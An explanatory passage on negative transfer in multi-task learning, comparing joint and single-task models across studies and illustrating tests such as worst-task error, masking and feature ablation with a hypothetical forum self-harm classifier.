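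Joint training improved eight of the ten tasks but worsened the other two. AUROC for predicting the winner fell from 0.8353 to 0.8210, and the error in predicting the vehicle's position rose 7.2%, from 0.1159 to 0.1242. The mean relative change over all ten tasks was still about +3.0%, and mean AUROC over the five yes-or-no tasks, which include predicting the winner, rose from 0.777 to 0.803.

Peché and colleagues list all ten results for this first comparison, but they report only the average for each type of measure in their later experiments. In one of those experiments, the gradient-editing method of Yu and colleagues raised mean AUROC slightly, from 0.8030 to 0.8044. Readers can't tell from these averages whether the method fixed the prediction of the winner or made it worse.

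The size of a relative loss also depends on the scale. AUROC for predicting the winner fell by 1.7%, but the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order (1 minus the AUROC) rose from 16.5% to 17.9%, an increase of 8.7%. The same result would count as a small loss or a fairly large one in Δm, depending on which measure the researchers chose.

Even after this loss, the joint model predicted the winner better than it predicted survival, for which joint training had raised AUROC to 0.7533. Negative transfer is measured relative to a single-task model, so a task can lose from sharing and still work well, or gain from it and still be too inaccurate to use. The forum's operator therefore also needs a minimum standard for performance on self-harm that doesn't depend on the comparison.

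The stopping rule may partly explain why joint training made position predictions worse. Peché and colleagues ended joint training when the mean validation loss over all tasks stopped improving, but they stopped the separate position model according to its own loss. Judging by the single-task losses, position contributes only about 0.5% of the mean. Its squared error rose by about 15% under joint training, which adds only 0.0002 to a mean loss of roughly 0.27, so the increase could hardly have affected when training stopped. This explanation is weaker for predicting the winner, because that task's loss is one of the largest. Peché and colleagues describe the task as especially long-term and hard, but they don't test why its performance fell. Finding the cause would require removing the other tasks one at a time.

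They ran three trials and give no confidence intervals or significance tests, and they warn against reading much into small differences.

### Hundreds of targets and dozens of studies

It is hard to tell from only three or ten tasks how often joint training makes a task worse. In *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves*, Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal (2026) studied 244 tasks at once, each predicting whether a chemical compound acts on a particular protein. Their dataset has 50,522 compounds but labels for only about 222,000 of the 12.3 million possible compound–protein pairs, and sharing is supposed to help when labels are this scarce.

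Joint training improved AUROC on 137 tasks "at a nominally significant level". It improved AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, on 94. AUPR depends more heavily on how many of the highest-scoring compounds are real hits. At least 43 tasks therefore had a significant gain in AUROC but not in AUPR. "Nominally" means that the results were not corrected for the number of tests. With 244 tests at the usual 5% level, about 12 would be significant by chance.

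The text doesn't report how many tasks got worse. The 107 tasks without a significant gain in AUROC may include real losses, small gains, and changes too small to detect. The result shows that sharing often helped, but not how often it did harm.

Millinghoffer and colleagues also looked at whether more data would change the picture. For each task, they fitted the curve

performance = c − exp(b − a·n)

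where n is the number of training examples, a describes how fast performance improves and c is the ceiling it approaches. They fitted it once for separate training and once for joint training. The change in a task's AUROC went along with the change in its ceiling (rank correlation 0.51) and was unrelated to the change in speed (−0.01). If the fitted ceilings are right, more labels wouldn't make the effects of sharing disappear, whether good or bad. The ceilings are extrapolations, though, from training sets of at most nine-tenths of the data.

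The best available figure for the literature as a whole covers only one area, the prediction of online purchases and other "conversions". *MTL-MHOL* cites a 2026 review by Xue and colleagues, in which 20 of 34 studies reported improvements over single-task models and the rest had mixed or inconsistent results. Those other 14 can't simply be counted as failures, because a mixed result can include gains. The 20 successes may also overstate the benefit, since researchers who propose a joint model have more reason to publish when it outperforms single-task models.

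*MTL-MHOL* describes a model that predicts whether visitors to a company's website will convert, with an auxiliary task of predicting their engagement, measured by the number of pages they visit. On one company's data, the auxiliary task helped when the model predicted engagement as a continuous quantity. When the model instead predicted only whether a session was among the most engaged 10%, it did slightly worse than a model with no auxiliary task. The continuous version scored 12.0 and the yes-or-no version 10.7 (higher is better), with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.1 across test periods. This is weak evidence that the same behavioural data can help or harm depending on how the auxiliary labels encode it.

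### How much of the harm is poor tuning?

A joint model can also do badly because it was poorly tuned. This objection grew out of a dispute about specialised training methods such as those in the NYUv2 table. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) defends the plain sum of losses. Millinghoffer and colleagues cite another 2022 paper, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, as evidence that the specialised methods bring only a very modest improvement or no significant one. If careful tuning can make the plain sum perform as well as these methods, the 18.5% loss on normals may be due more to poor tuning than to sharing.

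Published tables give this objection some support. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also reports results on NYUv2, with the same single-task scores as Hassanpour and colleagues. FAMO is 1.3% worse than single-task training on normals in one paper, with a Δm of +4.10, and 10.2% worse in the other, with a Δm of −0.16. The method, dataset and baseline are nominally the same, so the difference must come from something about the runs, though not necessarily tuning.

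The weight on a task's loss can matter as much. *MTL-MHOL* includes a simpler multitask model as a comparison. On one company's data, raising that model's auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.9 improved its score on the primary task by about 35%. A researcher who had tried only 0.1 might well have blamed the auxiliary task for the lower score.

The plain sum's Δm on Cityscapes also differs between the two papers, at −14.11 in Hassanpour and colleagues and −22.60 in Zhou and colleagues. In the table by Hassanpour and colleagues, the plain sum and another method have identical scores on all four measures, which looks like a copying error, so the difference should not count as evidence about tuning.

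The drop in performance on normals, however, is very consistent. All 14 joint methods in the table by Hassanpour and colleagues do worse than single-task training on the average of the five normals measures, though ConicGrad is only barely worse. Chance differences in tuning would not usually hurt the same task in all 14 methods, but a shared architecture or training schedule that happens to suit normals poorly could. The second paper does not independently confirm the result, because ten of its joint methods have the same scores as in the first, apart from rounding. These matching scores probably come from earlier work.

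Zhou and colleagues show that this drop in performance can be avoided. When the gradients conflict badly, their method, COST, moves the backbone to a different set of weights with nearly the same losses but less conflict, and then resumes training. The resulting model beats the single-task baselines on all five surface-normal measures, by 2.0% on average. It also gains about 19% on depth and 0.4% on segmentation, although one of the two segmentation measures is slightly worse. So three tasks can share a backbone on NYUv2 with little or no drop in performance on any of them.

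Poor tuning of the single-task models can also hide harm from sharing. Researchers keep testing new joint methods on NYUv2, while these two papers report the same single-task scores. If better tuning would improve the single-task models too, sharing harms performance more than the tables show. Peché and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation and recommend that future work optimise the single-task baselines independently. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of tuning trials, include the loss weights in the joint model's search, and repeat the best setting of each with several seeds.

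The tables are good evidence that joint models, as researchers train them, often do worse on some task, but weaker evidence that sharing is the cause. The cause matters much less to the forum's operator, who is deciding whether to use the model, than to someone trying to build a better one, because the self-harm classifier misses the same messages whether the cause is sharing or poor tuning.

### Mean rank and worst-task error

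Many papers report a *mean rank* next to Δm. Researchers rank all the joint methods on each measure, with 1 for the best, and average each method's ranks. This keeps one huge gain, such as the one on depth, from dominating the result. An alternative is *worst-task error*, the change on whichever task does worst against its single-task baseline. For the six methods on NYUv2, the two compare as follows:

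| Method | Mean rank (lower is better) | Worst task |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 10.67 | −18.5% (normals) |
| MGDA | 7.44 | −13.2% (segmentation) |
| Nash-MTL | 3.67 | −3.2% (normals) |
| FAMO | 4.78 | −1.3% (normals) |
| SDMGrad | 2.78 | −2.6% (normals) |
| ConicGrad | 2.89 | −0.2% (normals) |

SDMGrad has the best mean rank, but ConicGrad has the smallest loss on its worst task. Nash-MTL and FAMO have almost the same Δm, but Nash-MTL has the better mean rank and FAMO has the lower worst-task error. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' results, the existing method FairGrad has a better mean rank than COST (3.00 against 3.22), but FairGrad is about 1% worse than single-task training on normals, while COST is better than single-task training on all three tasks.

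Mean rank can miss a failed task because it compares joint methods only with each other. A method could come first on every measure and still be worse than single-task training on all of them. On Cityscapes, Nash-MTL has the best mean rank in the table by Hassanpour and colleagues, although its relative depth error is 26% higher than the single-task model's. A method's rank also depends on its competitors. Nash-MTL has the same NYUv2 scores in both papers, but its mean rank is 3.67 in one and 3.11 in the other.

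Worst-task error would have revealed the loss in every example so far. In the tank study, the worst task's change was −7.2%, while the mean was +3.0%. But the worst of many noisy results looks bad even if nothing is wrong. Suppose sharing has no effect, and random variation shifts each task's measured change by about 2% (one standard deviation). The worst of ten tasks would then show a loss of about 3% on average, and the worst of 244 tasks, the number in the drug study, would show a loss of between 5% and 6%.

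One way to allow for this is to train the single-task models a second time with new seeds and compare the two sets. The largest drop on any task between them shows how bad the worst task can look without any sharing. The forum's operator knows in advance which task matters most, so she can more simply compare the joint model with the separate one on self-harm alone, over several seeds, which avoids picking out the worst of many results.

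## Experiments that vary how much is shared

Comparisons with single-task models are weak evidence about causes, because the models usually differ in other ways besides sharing. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing only the sharing or how the tasks relate to each other.

### Overlapping hidden units

In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) controlled the amount of sharing directly. They trained a network for a simulated drone over an ocean. The network had two inputs, a GPS location and a camera image, and two outputs, a position in the image and a type of object, such as a whale or a boat. Each of the four input-output pairings was a task.

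A further input selects the task by switching on or off the network's *hidden units*, which are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Ravi and colleagues fixed these switches so that the tasks shared anywhere from 0% to 100% of their hidden units, then trained the rest of the network as usual.

With more overlap, the network learned the tasks faster but got worse at doing two of them in a single pass. Suppose it has to find a GPS location in the image while naming the object that the camera sees. If the tasks share all their units, the units that encode the GPS location and those that encode the image both feed the position output and the object output. When the network does one task at a time, the switches turn off the irrelevant input and output, so the signals don't mix.

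A network like this could pass a separate test for each task and still fail when two tasks run together. Those tests therefore have to run under the conditions in which people use the model.

Some interference remained even with no overlap, so the switches didn't control everything that the tasks shared. Reducing overlap also left each task with fewer units in total, because the unshared units are split among the tasks. This loss of capacity may account for part of the slower learning.

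In another experiment, Ravi and colleagues started with heavily shared units and let training change the switches. They varied how often the network practised two tasks at once, from 0% to 90% of the time, but kept the examples and their order the same. With more of this practice, the network learned more slowly and its representations of the tasks became less alike, especially in the later layers. Training on one task at a time put no pressure on the network to separate its representations of the tasks, because interference between simultaneous tasks never added to the loss.

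The forum's classifier isn't at risk of this particular interference, because its three heads all make predictions about the same message. A model that processes two unrelated inputs at once is at greater risk.

### Borrowing another task's features

The forum's classifier is more exposed to a problem described in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). A shared backbone has to encode the features that every task needs, so each head also has access to features that matter only to the other tasks. If two tasks' labels are correlated in the training data, a head can use the other task's features as a shortcut, which stops working when the correlation changes.

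Suppose the forum's training messages about self-harm came mostly from its health section. Let *m* be the probability that the two labels agree, meaning that a message is both about health and a sign of risk, or neither. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each label is positive half the time. If the wording of a message gives no direct evidence about self-harm, but the topic features make health likely with probability *q*, the best estimate of the risk is

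P(risk) = m·q + (1 − m)(1 − q)

With *m* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.9, this gives 0.82, so the forum flags the message. If people later start discussing self-harm equally in every section, *m* falls to 0.5 and the correct estimate is 0.5 whatever the topic. The trained head still gives 0.82 to an ambiguous message about health. It gives 0.18 to an equally ambiguous message that is probably about sport (*q* = 0.1), and the forum doesn't flag it.

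Hu and colleagues prove that the best classifier for one task uses the other task's features whenever *m* differs from 0.5. They add that even at 0.5, a classifier trained on limited data will give those features some weight, because it fits noise.

The proof doesn't quite show that sharing is to blame. It concerns the best classifier with access to both sets of features, and a model trained on self-harm alone could also learn to recognise talk of health from the text. Hu and colleagues argue that a shared backbone must keep the other task's features, while a separate model can drop them. Experiments are needed to test whether separate models actually do.

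The experiments tested this on two artificial datasets where the features belonging to each task were known. One consists of random numbers with a built-in correlation between two labels. The other shows two handwritten digits side by side, with one task for each digit. The pairs of digits in the training images never occur in the test images, so a model that has learned which digits go together will make mistakes.

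To measure the shortcut, Hu and colleagues calculated how strongly each answer responds to small changes in each feature. The *spurious score* is the share of this response that comes from features irrelevant to the task, so the ideal score is 0.

| Dataset and model | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the correlation changes | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, separate | 0.931 | 0.906 | 0.128 |
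| Random numbers, joint | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.246 |
| Digits, separate | 0.981 | 0.874 | 0.261 |
| Digits, joint | 0.987 | 0.846 | 0.328 |

The joint models relied more on irrelevant features than the separate models and did 2.4 and 2.8 percentage points worse on the new data. They fitted the training data slightly better, so the gap can't be due to underfitting, as it would be if the tasks had competed for too narrow a backbone.

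The separate models also used the shortcut. On the digits, accuracy dropped between training and test by 10.7 points for the separate models and 14.1 points for the joint one, so about three quarters of the joint model's drop would probably have happened without sharing. On the random numbers, the drops were 2.5 points for the separate models and 5.4 for the joint one, so sharing accounts for more than half of the joint model's drop. Some of each drop may be ordinary overfitting. The comparisons have no error bars, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

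The harm may grow with the number of tasks. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with two to eight tasks, the joint model trailed the separate models by 2.8 points with two tasks, 2.7 with five and 7.8 with eight. With eight tasks, its accuracy was 0.719, and 59% of its response came from irrelevant features, compared with 44% for the separate models. Hu and colleagues attribute this series to the random-number data, but the two-task figures are identical to those they report elsewhere for the digits, so it isn't clear which dataset the series comes from.

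Real data offer some support. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, Hu and colleagues treated each genre as a task and trained a model whose backbone consists of several modules. The children's films task relied on a module that responded to title words such as "strip" and "die". That module helped on the training data but hurt on the validation data. Hu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this happened because some children's titles contain the word "club", which often appears alongside those words in the titles of crime and war films.

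But joint training can still be a good choice overall despite shortcuts. Hu and colleagues compared models on five benchmarks, mostly with splits chosen to make the test data differ from the training data. Separate models did 2.7% worse on average than a plain joint model. They did 3.3% better on the digits and 0.2% better on MovieLens, but 2.5%, 2.4% and 12.2% worse on three sets of real images. On those image sets, sharing helped more than any shortcuts hurt, at least on average over each benchmark's tasks.

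Joint training can also be improved. Hu and colleagues' method encourages the modules to encode different things and discourages each task from using modules whose usefulness varies between the training and validation data. It outperformed the plain joint model by 5.5% on average. The comparison is reasonably fair because the competing methods also had access to the validation data.

A label-correlation shortcut is easy to miss, since it improves results for as long as the correlation lasts. If the forum's operator tests the self-harm head on messages from the same source as the training data, the shortcut raises its score, and a per-task check will make the head look better than it is. She needs test messages that break the correlation, such as signs of self-harm in threads about sport and harmless messages about health. (Masking the topic features would be another way to look for the shortcut.)

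### Do more tasks make a model harder to attack?

Other researchers have studied how joint models handle adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a wrong answer. Mao and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that models are vulnerable to these attacks partly because they learn too few tasks.

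Part of their case concerns attacks on all tasks at once. Suppose a model has M tasks, and each task's loss is equally sensitive to small changes in the input. If every pair of these sensitivities has a correlation of ρ, the sensitivity of the average loss, relative to that of a single task, is about

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

With four unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), it is half as large as with one task, because a change that harms one task does little to the others. At ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.79 of the one-task value, and if all the tasks respond in the same way (ρ = 1), adding tasks doesn't reduce it.

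This protects the average, but the forum's operator most needs to protect the self-harm head. Someone who wants to get a message past that head doesn't care whether the topic head still works, and the self-harm loss is as sensitive as before. Mao and colleagues also reported that joint training made individual tasks harder to attack. That claim matters more to the operator, but it doesn't follow from the averaging argument, so it depends entirely on the experiments.

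In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning: Promises and Illusions*, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) disputed how general the benefit is. They found that it depends on which tasks a developer adds and that it doesn't hold against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular model. Adding tasks indiscriminately can therefore give a false sense of security.

The two papers are compatible if some auxiliary tasks make a given primary task more robust and others don't. In that case, the number of tasks is a poor guide to robustness, and the operator would have to test the self-harm head against attacks aimed at it alone.

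### New facts that stay with one task

Shortcuts and attacks exploit what a model has already learned, but a shared representation can also fail when the model has to learn something new. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses a small artificial world to test whether a fact learned through one task becomes available to every task that uses the same representation.

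The world consists of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer questions about cities that they knew only by arbitrary numbers. There were seven tasks:

- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners
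- whether one city lies inside the area enclosed by others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

The models never received the coordinates, but coordinates are enough to answer every question. A model with a good internal map could therefore use it for all seven tasks.

Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Park compared the models using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which lists how similar each model's representations of every pair of cities are, then scores how well two models' lists agree, from 0 to 1. CKA was as low as 0.48 between some single-task models, but above 0.84 for every pair he compared of models trained on two tasks each, including pairs with no task in common.

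Joint training also let the models learn to tell whether two lines cross. They couldn't learn this when they trained on that task alone, but they learned it alongside any other task. A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all. Park then plotted the cities in two dimensions using *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which the representations vary most, and the plot looked like a map of the world.

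Next, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task model on 100,000 questions about them, all from one task. He mixed in some of the original data so that the model wouldn't forget the old cities. He then tested the model's knowledge of Atlantis on every task and repeated the procedure with other tasks as the source of the new facts.

The results form a matrix with a row for each task used in fine-tuning and a column for each task tested. A score of 0 means that the model is no better at questions about Atlantis than before fine-tuning, and 1 means that it is as good as it is with ordinary cities. For tasks with numerical answers, the score is

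log(error before / error after) / log(error before / error on ordinary cities)

If fine-tuning cuts the error from 1,000 to 100, and the error on ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on angles made the model much better at using the Atlantis cities in all the tasks, but after fine-tuning on distances it could use them only to calculate distances.

Models trained only on distance also had the representations least similar to those of the other single-task models. Park calls such a task *divergent*. More generally, if two tasks produced similar representations when trained separately, fine-tuning the seven-task model on one tended to help more with the other. The correlation is weak, but any correlation is surprising because the seven-task model had learned all the tasks together and seemed to use one map for them.

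Park then fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks. He expected each pair to do as well on any test as the better of its two members:

improvement from tasks j and k together = max(improvement from j, improvement from k)

In many of the six pairs that included distance, adding the distance questions left the model worse at using Atlantis in other tasks than if Park had fine-tuned it on the pair's other task alone. This happened even though the distance questions were correct and consistent with the rest of the data.

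To find out what had gone wrong, Park trained a *linear probe*, which estimates a city's coordinates from a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation, on 4,000 ordinary cities and then applied it to Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it didn't.

His explanation is that divergent tasks use *hidden spaces*, parts of the representation that neither PCA nor probing reveals. PCA shows only the directions with the most variation, and a linear probe detects only the information it was trained to detect. If fine-tuning on distances stores a new city's position outside the map that these methods reveal, the distance task can use that position but the other tasks can't.

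When Park included Atlantis in the original training data, the probe located it as accurately as any other city, so the city's position in the ocean wasn't the problem. Distance data did the same harm to a model with about four times as many parameters, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the problem either.

The hidden spaces remain a hypothesis. The probe's errors suggest that the new cities are missing from the usual map, but they don't show where the model stored them. Park describes the findings as correlational and doesn't claim to have found the mechanism. The evidence that divergent tasks form a category also comes from a single example, distance, in small models of an artificial world.

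If the effect occurs in larger models, it would be easy to overlook. Suppose a new slang term for self-harm appears on the forum, and the operator retrains the backbone on topic labels for messages that contain it. The topic head may handle the new messages well while the self-harm head still can't interpret the term. Her old self-harm test set wouldn't reveal this because it contains no such messages, and neither would a tidy plot of the representation made from messages the model already handled. She would have to test the self-harm head on new messages that use the term.

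### A monitor with its own branch

An auxiliary task can also signal that the primary one may be failing. Object detectors, which find and label the objects in an image, perform worse when the image is blurred, noisy or foggy. This failure can go unnoticed because a detector that finds nothing in a badly degraded photograph gives the same output as it would for an empty street. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a monitor that measures how much an image differs from clean ones.

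A detector should recognise a car whether or not the picture is blurred, so its training favours features that blur doesn't change. The monitor, however, needs features that do change with blur. If both losses adjusted the same backbone, the detector could become less accurate and the monitor less sensitive.

In their main experiments, Becker and colleagues avoid this conflict with a two-path design. A standard detector keeps its own training objective, and the monitor runs beside it as a small branch that uses features from several layers of the detector's backbone. This preserves detection accuracy by design, so those experiments don't measure how much joint training would have reduced it.

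The researchers train the branch on clean photographs that they have damaged in various ways. Training moves the branch's outputs for two different photographs closer together if the photographs have the same damage, and further apart if the damage differs. The monitor's score for a new image is the distance between the branch's output for that image and its average output for clean images.

Becker and colleagues tested whether several signals could distinguish clean images from damaged ones. The table gives the AUROC for the mildest and most severe damage. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

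| Signal | Mildest damage | Most severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a detector (best of those tested at the highest severity) | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Distance from clean images, last backbone layer, no extra training | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Distance from clean images, six backbone layers, no extra training | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Trained monitor, last backbone layer only | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Full monitor | 0.89 | 0.97 |

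Without extra training, features from the last layer barely distinguished mildly damaged images from clean ones, as one would expect if training for detection suppresses signs of image quality. But a monitor trained on this layer alone did much better, which suggests that the information was still there in a less obvious form. As in Park's experiment, a simple measurement of the representation did not detect something that training could use.

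The monitor performed at chance on darkened images at four of the five severity levels and detected them reliably only at the highest. It was also weaker on real weather. When its training data included no simulated weather, its AUROC for heavy snow, dense fog and heavy rain ranged from 0.64 to 0.91 across three driving datasets. Adding simulated weather raised the range to 0.72–0.97.

Even a perfect measure of image quality wouldn't measure detection accuracy, because a detector can also fail on a clear image of an unusual scene. Becker and colleagues compared the monitor's results with the detector's across 24 types of image damage at five severities. Damage that was easier for the monitor to detect usually did more harm to the detector (rank correlation 0.85), but the monitor's AUROC was a poor guide to the size of that harm (linear correlation 0.41). A user who takes a good monitor score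 as proof that the detector works is substituting image quality for detection accuracy.

The forum's operator could use the same design for a monitor that recognises garbled or machine-translated text. If she trains the monitor on the backbone's output but doesn't let its loss change the backbone, the self-harm scores stay exactly the same. The monitor's labels can't improve those scores either, so she gives up the main benefit of training tasks together. She may also have to retrain the monitor whenever she changes the backbone, as Becker and colleagues warn about their own branch.

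## Masking an auxiliary task and other tests that isolate one task

The forum's operator can't build her classifier a dozen times with different amounts of sharing, but she can take one part of it away and see how well the self-harm task does. Researchers use the word masking for at least four operations:

| Operation | Stage | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the auxiliary loss (λ = 0) | Training | Whether the auxiliary task helped the model learn the primary task |
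| Skipping missing labels in the loss | Training | How many examples each task really learns from |
| Blanking an auxiliary input or output | Use | Whether the primary answer depends on that signal |
| Ablating shared features | Use | Whether the primary head relies on features that the auxiliary head uses |

### Retraining without the auxiliary loss

Setting λ to 0 and retraining from scratch shows what the auxiliary task contributed to learning. In *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning*, Goldfeder, So and Lipson (2025) trained a network to sort small photographs into 20 broad categories. Its accuracy was 71.9% when it learned only that task and 75.5% when it also learned to name the 100 narrower classes within those categories.

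*Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (Shimaya, 2026) made the same comparison for nine auxiliary tasks in medical imaging. The primary task was to find malignant masses in mammograms or highly suspicious nodules in lung CT scans. Each auxiliary task was to predict something a radiologist would note, such as the shape of a mass or its type of margin (edge). The scores are average precision, which is higher if the detector finds more of the dangerous cases with fewer false alarms.

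| Auxiliary task | Mammograms | Lung CT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 56.6 |
| Margin | 63.2 | 54.9 |
| Shape | 59.2 | – |
| Distortion | 62.3 | – |
| Radiologist's overall assessment | 62.4 | – |
| Calcification | – | 55.6 |
| Lobulation (rounded bulges) | – | 57.4 |
| Spiculation (spikes) | – | 58.1 |
| Texture | – | 57.4 |

Three of the nine auxiliary tasks lowered the score. The margin task had the best result of any single task on mammograms and the worst on CT scans, so a task that helps on one dataset may not help on another. The test sets contained about 400 images each and the scores have no error bars, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

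Even the improvement from margin depends on the operating point. At a strict threshold that allowed one false alarm per ten mammograms, the model trained with margin found 50.7% of the malignant masses, compared with 52.1% for the model trained without any auxiliary task.

The accuracy of the auxiliary head was also a poor guide to whether its task helped the diagnosis. By Shimaya's counts, the margin head was right on about 41% of masses and recognised none of the 49 "obscured" margins. The shape head was right on about 45%, but training with shape lowered the primary score. Shimaya suggests that shape is only weakly connected with malignancy in mammograms.

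Training without the auxiliary task (λ = 0) doesn't measure how much a jointly trained model relies on that task, because the model trained without it can learn to use other features instead. On Criteo, a public advertising dataset, *MTL-MHOL* predicts purchases with clicks as the auxiliary task. Removing the click task lowered its score from 36.7 to 36.3, a change of less than half the standard deviation across test periods. The jointly trained model might still depend heavily on features it learned from clicks.

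### Skipping missing labels

If a message has no self-harm label, training has to leave it out of the self-harm loss. The usual way is to multiply each example's loss by a mask *m*, which is 1 if the label exists and 0 if it doesn't:

L_primary = Σ mᵢℓᵢ / Σ mᵢ

A task's weight in training depends on the number its loss is divided by. If 1,000 of 100,000 messages have self-harm labels and the loss is divided by all 100,000, the self-harm task gets only a hundredth of its intended weight.

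Counting the unmasked labels shows how little data a task may have, but this kind of masking doesn't test whether one task depends on another. Masking can also cause a failure if the missing labels aren't a random sample. In the Criteo data, a purchase is known as soon as it happens, but a non-purchase is certain only after 12 days. A model that uses every label known so far is therefore trained on recent buyers but not on recent visitors who didn't buy.

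About 4.9% of the advertisement views in that dataset led to a purchase. The average prediction of a plain network with no auxiliary task was off by 3.4 percentage points, and adding the click task reduced this error only to 3.2 points. *MTL-MHOL* divides the 12 days into four periods and gives each its own head, so training can use the label for an early period as soon as that period ends. Its average prediction was off by less than 0.3 points.

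The networks ranked examples about equally well, so a ranking measure would have missed this bias. Shifting all the plain network's outputs by a constant raised its score from 28.9 to 36.7, the same as the full method's. The bias therefore accounted for almost the whole gap between them. The paper describes the corrected score as optimistic because the correction needs a set of settled labels, which may not match later data.

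The forum could have the same problem if moderators confirm real cases within a day but take two weeks to close harmless ones. The self-harm head would then overestimate risk and could fail closed, while its AUROC stayed the same.

### Blanking an auxiliary output

Blanking an output at test time is informative only if another part of the model uses that output. Shimaya tested models in which the malignancy head receives the auxiliary prediction along with the image features. He replaced that prediction with the correct label, which tests the same connection as blanking it would.

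On mammograms, this left the score unchanged at 59.7 for shape and 61.9 for margin, and lowered it from 61.2 to 61.1 for distortion. But for the radiologist's overall assessment, the score rose from 61.6 to 68.9. The malignancy head evidently made little use of the first three predictions but depended a good deal on the fourth, as one would expect, since the assessment is itself a judgement of how suspicious a mass looks. If the assessment head in this design failed, the diagnosis would probably suffer too.

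The forum's heads don't receive each other's outputs, so the operator would have to change the shared features instead.

### Ablating shared features

Shimaya also worked with models whose heads share only the image features. For each image, he changed the features *h* in the direction that would bring the auxiliary prediction closer to a chosen label, then ran the malignancy head again:

h_new = h − α∇L_auxiliary

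Here ∇L_auxiliary is the slope of the auxiliary loss with respect to the features, and α sets the size of the change. All the weights stay as they are.

With correct assessment labels, the mammogram score rose from 62.4 to 69.8. Random labels left it almost unchanged at 62.2, so the improvement came from the information in the labels. On CT scans, random labels lowered the score more, from 55.6 to 49.4 with calcification and from 58.1 to 52.6 with spiculation. Disturbing the shared features through one head can therefore lower another head's score, even though the heads have no direct connection.

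Ablation removes a feature, often by setting it to zero. This can exaggerate how much a head depends on the feature. Suppose a feature of the forum's backbone averages 10 and always lies between 9 and 11, and the self-harm head adds the feature's value minus 10 to its raw score. On real messages, the feature changes the score by at most 1, but setting it to zero subtracts 10 from every score, and the head flags nothing. The head fails because it receives a value the backbone never produces, so the failure is weak evidence that the head needs the feature to tell messages apart.

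One remedy is to replace the feature with its mean, which in this example changes no score by more than 1. But the mean can also be abnormal. If a feature is 1 for messages about health and 0 for all others, and half the messages are about health, its mean is 0.5, a value no real message has.

Another method is *resampling*, which gives each message the feature's value from a different, randomly chosen message. Every value is realistic, but the combinations of values may not be. A message about football could get a high value for health and a low value for medical vocabulary. If mean replacement and resampling both cause a large drop, the evidence for dependence is much stronger than if only zeroing does.

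The operator can also retrain the head without the feature. This avoids abnormal inputs, but it tests whether a head can learn the task without the feature, not whether the current head uses it. A head may rely entirely on one feature and still do equally well with another after retraining.

The operator can also make the opposite error. If two features carry the same information, removing either one alone may do no harm, and she could wrongly conclude that the head uses neither. She has to remove them together, as with the redundant auxiliary tasks for animal sounds.

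### When the self-harm head learns to recognise health

These tests can expose compensation that an ordinary per-task check misses. Suppose the operator has 1,000 validation messages, half of them about health and half showing a risk of self-harm. The two labels agree in 90% of cases:

| | Real risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|
| About health | 450 | 50 |
| Not about health | 50 | 450 |

The self-harm head has learned only the health feature. It flags every message about health and no others, so it is right on 900 of the 1,000 messages. Its true-positive rate is 90%, its false-positive rate is 10% and its AUROC is 0.90. It looks like a fairly good self-harm classifier by all these measures.

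Now compare it with a second head that uses real evidence of self-harm and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the message is about health:

| Test | Accuracy of the head that uses health | Accuracy of the head that uses self-harm evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 messages | 90% | 90% |
| The 900 where the labels agree | 100% | 90% |
| The 100 where they disagree | 0% | 90% |
| All messages, with the health feature resampled | about 50% | 90% |

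The operator can separate the two heads by either splitting the cases or masking the feature. Splitting requires both labels for the same messages, but the operator doesn't need to know where the backbone stores the health feature. Masking requires only self-harm labels, but the operator has to find the feature first.

Retraining with λ = 0 might not expose the problem, because separate models can learn such shortcuts too, as Hu and colleagues found.

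The operator should check both error rates, not only accuracy, especially if real cases are rare. If 20 of 1,000 messages showed a real risk, a head that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate. In Shimaya's study, the auxiliary head for distortion was right on 94% of masses but detected only 7 of the 23 distorted ones. A head that always predicted "normal" would have been right on 92%.

Correcting a shortcut requires giving more weight in training to the cases where the labels disagree. Raising the weight of the whole self-harm loss wouldn't do this, because the agreeing cases would gain weight too. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026) proposes extra heads that predict combinations of labels. For example, some models have one head that predicts whether a user clicks and a second that predicts whether a user who has clicked will buy. The second head can train only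 on users who clicked. An extra head that predicts purchases among all users lets the model learn from people who buy without clicking, even if they are rare. The researchers also tried duplicating the existing heads and raising their loss weights, but found no evidence that either helped.

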